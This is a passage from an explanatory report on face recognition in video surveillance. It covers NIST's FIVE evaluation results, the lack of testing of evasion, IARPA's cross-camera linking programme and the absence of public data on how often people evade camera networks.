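Recognition has improved a great deal since then. *Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) reports that between the 2015 and 2024 rounds of testing, the best miss rate fell from 24% to 3% in the sports arena, from 35% to 5% on a station or airport concourse, and from 26% to 1% in another public space. The software counts as successful if any track it creates for a person leads to a correct match, so it is not penalized for losing and restarting a track several times.

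None of these figures measures resistance to evasion. NIST's web page *Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* describes the people in the footage as neither cooperative nor actively uncooperative. The evaluation originally excluded recognition across multiple views, tracking from one camera to the next and the detection of evasion. The 2024 round again excluded re-identification and evasion.

Grother and colleagues briefly discuss evasion, writing that keeping one's head down or wearing a hat, glasses or a mask can be "100% effective". But an evader has to know where every camera is or keep this up all the time, so additional cameras may make evasion harder even when their views are far from independent.

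IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, also runs a programme on linking cameras. *Video Linking and Intelligence from Non-Collaborative Sensors* describes its aim as matching people, vehicles and eventually any object across videos from cameras whose positions and properties the software doesn't know in advance. This is close to the problem of following one person through a city, but the stated goal is to make matches, not to measure how well somebody can avoid being matched.

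No published test appears to have measured how often people succeed in evading a working network of cameras. Suppliers and police forces may have run such tests privately. The commercial car tests are the nearest public equivalent, but they involve traffic signs, which, unlike people, can't turn away from a camera or move out of its view.
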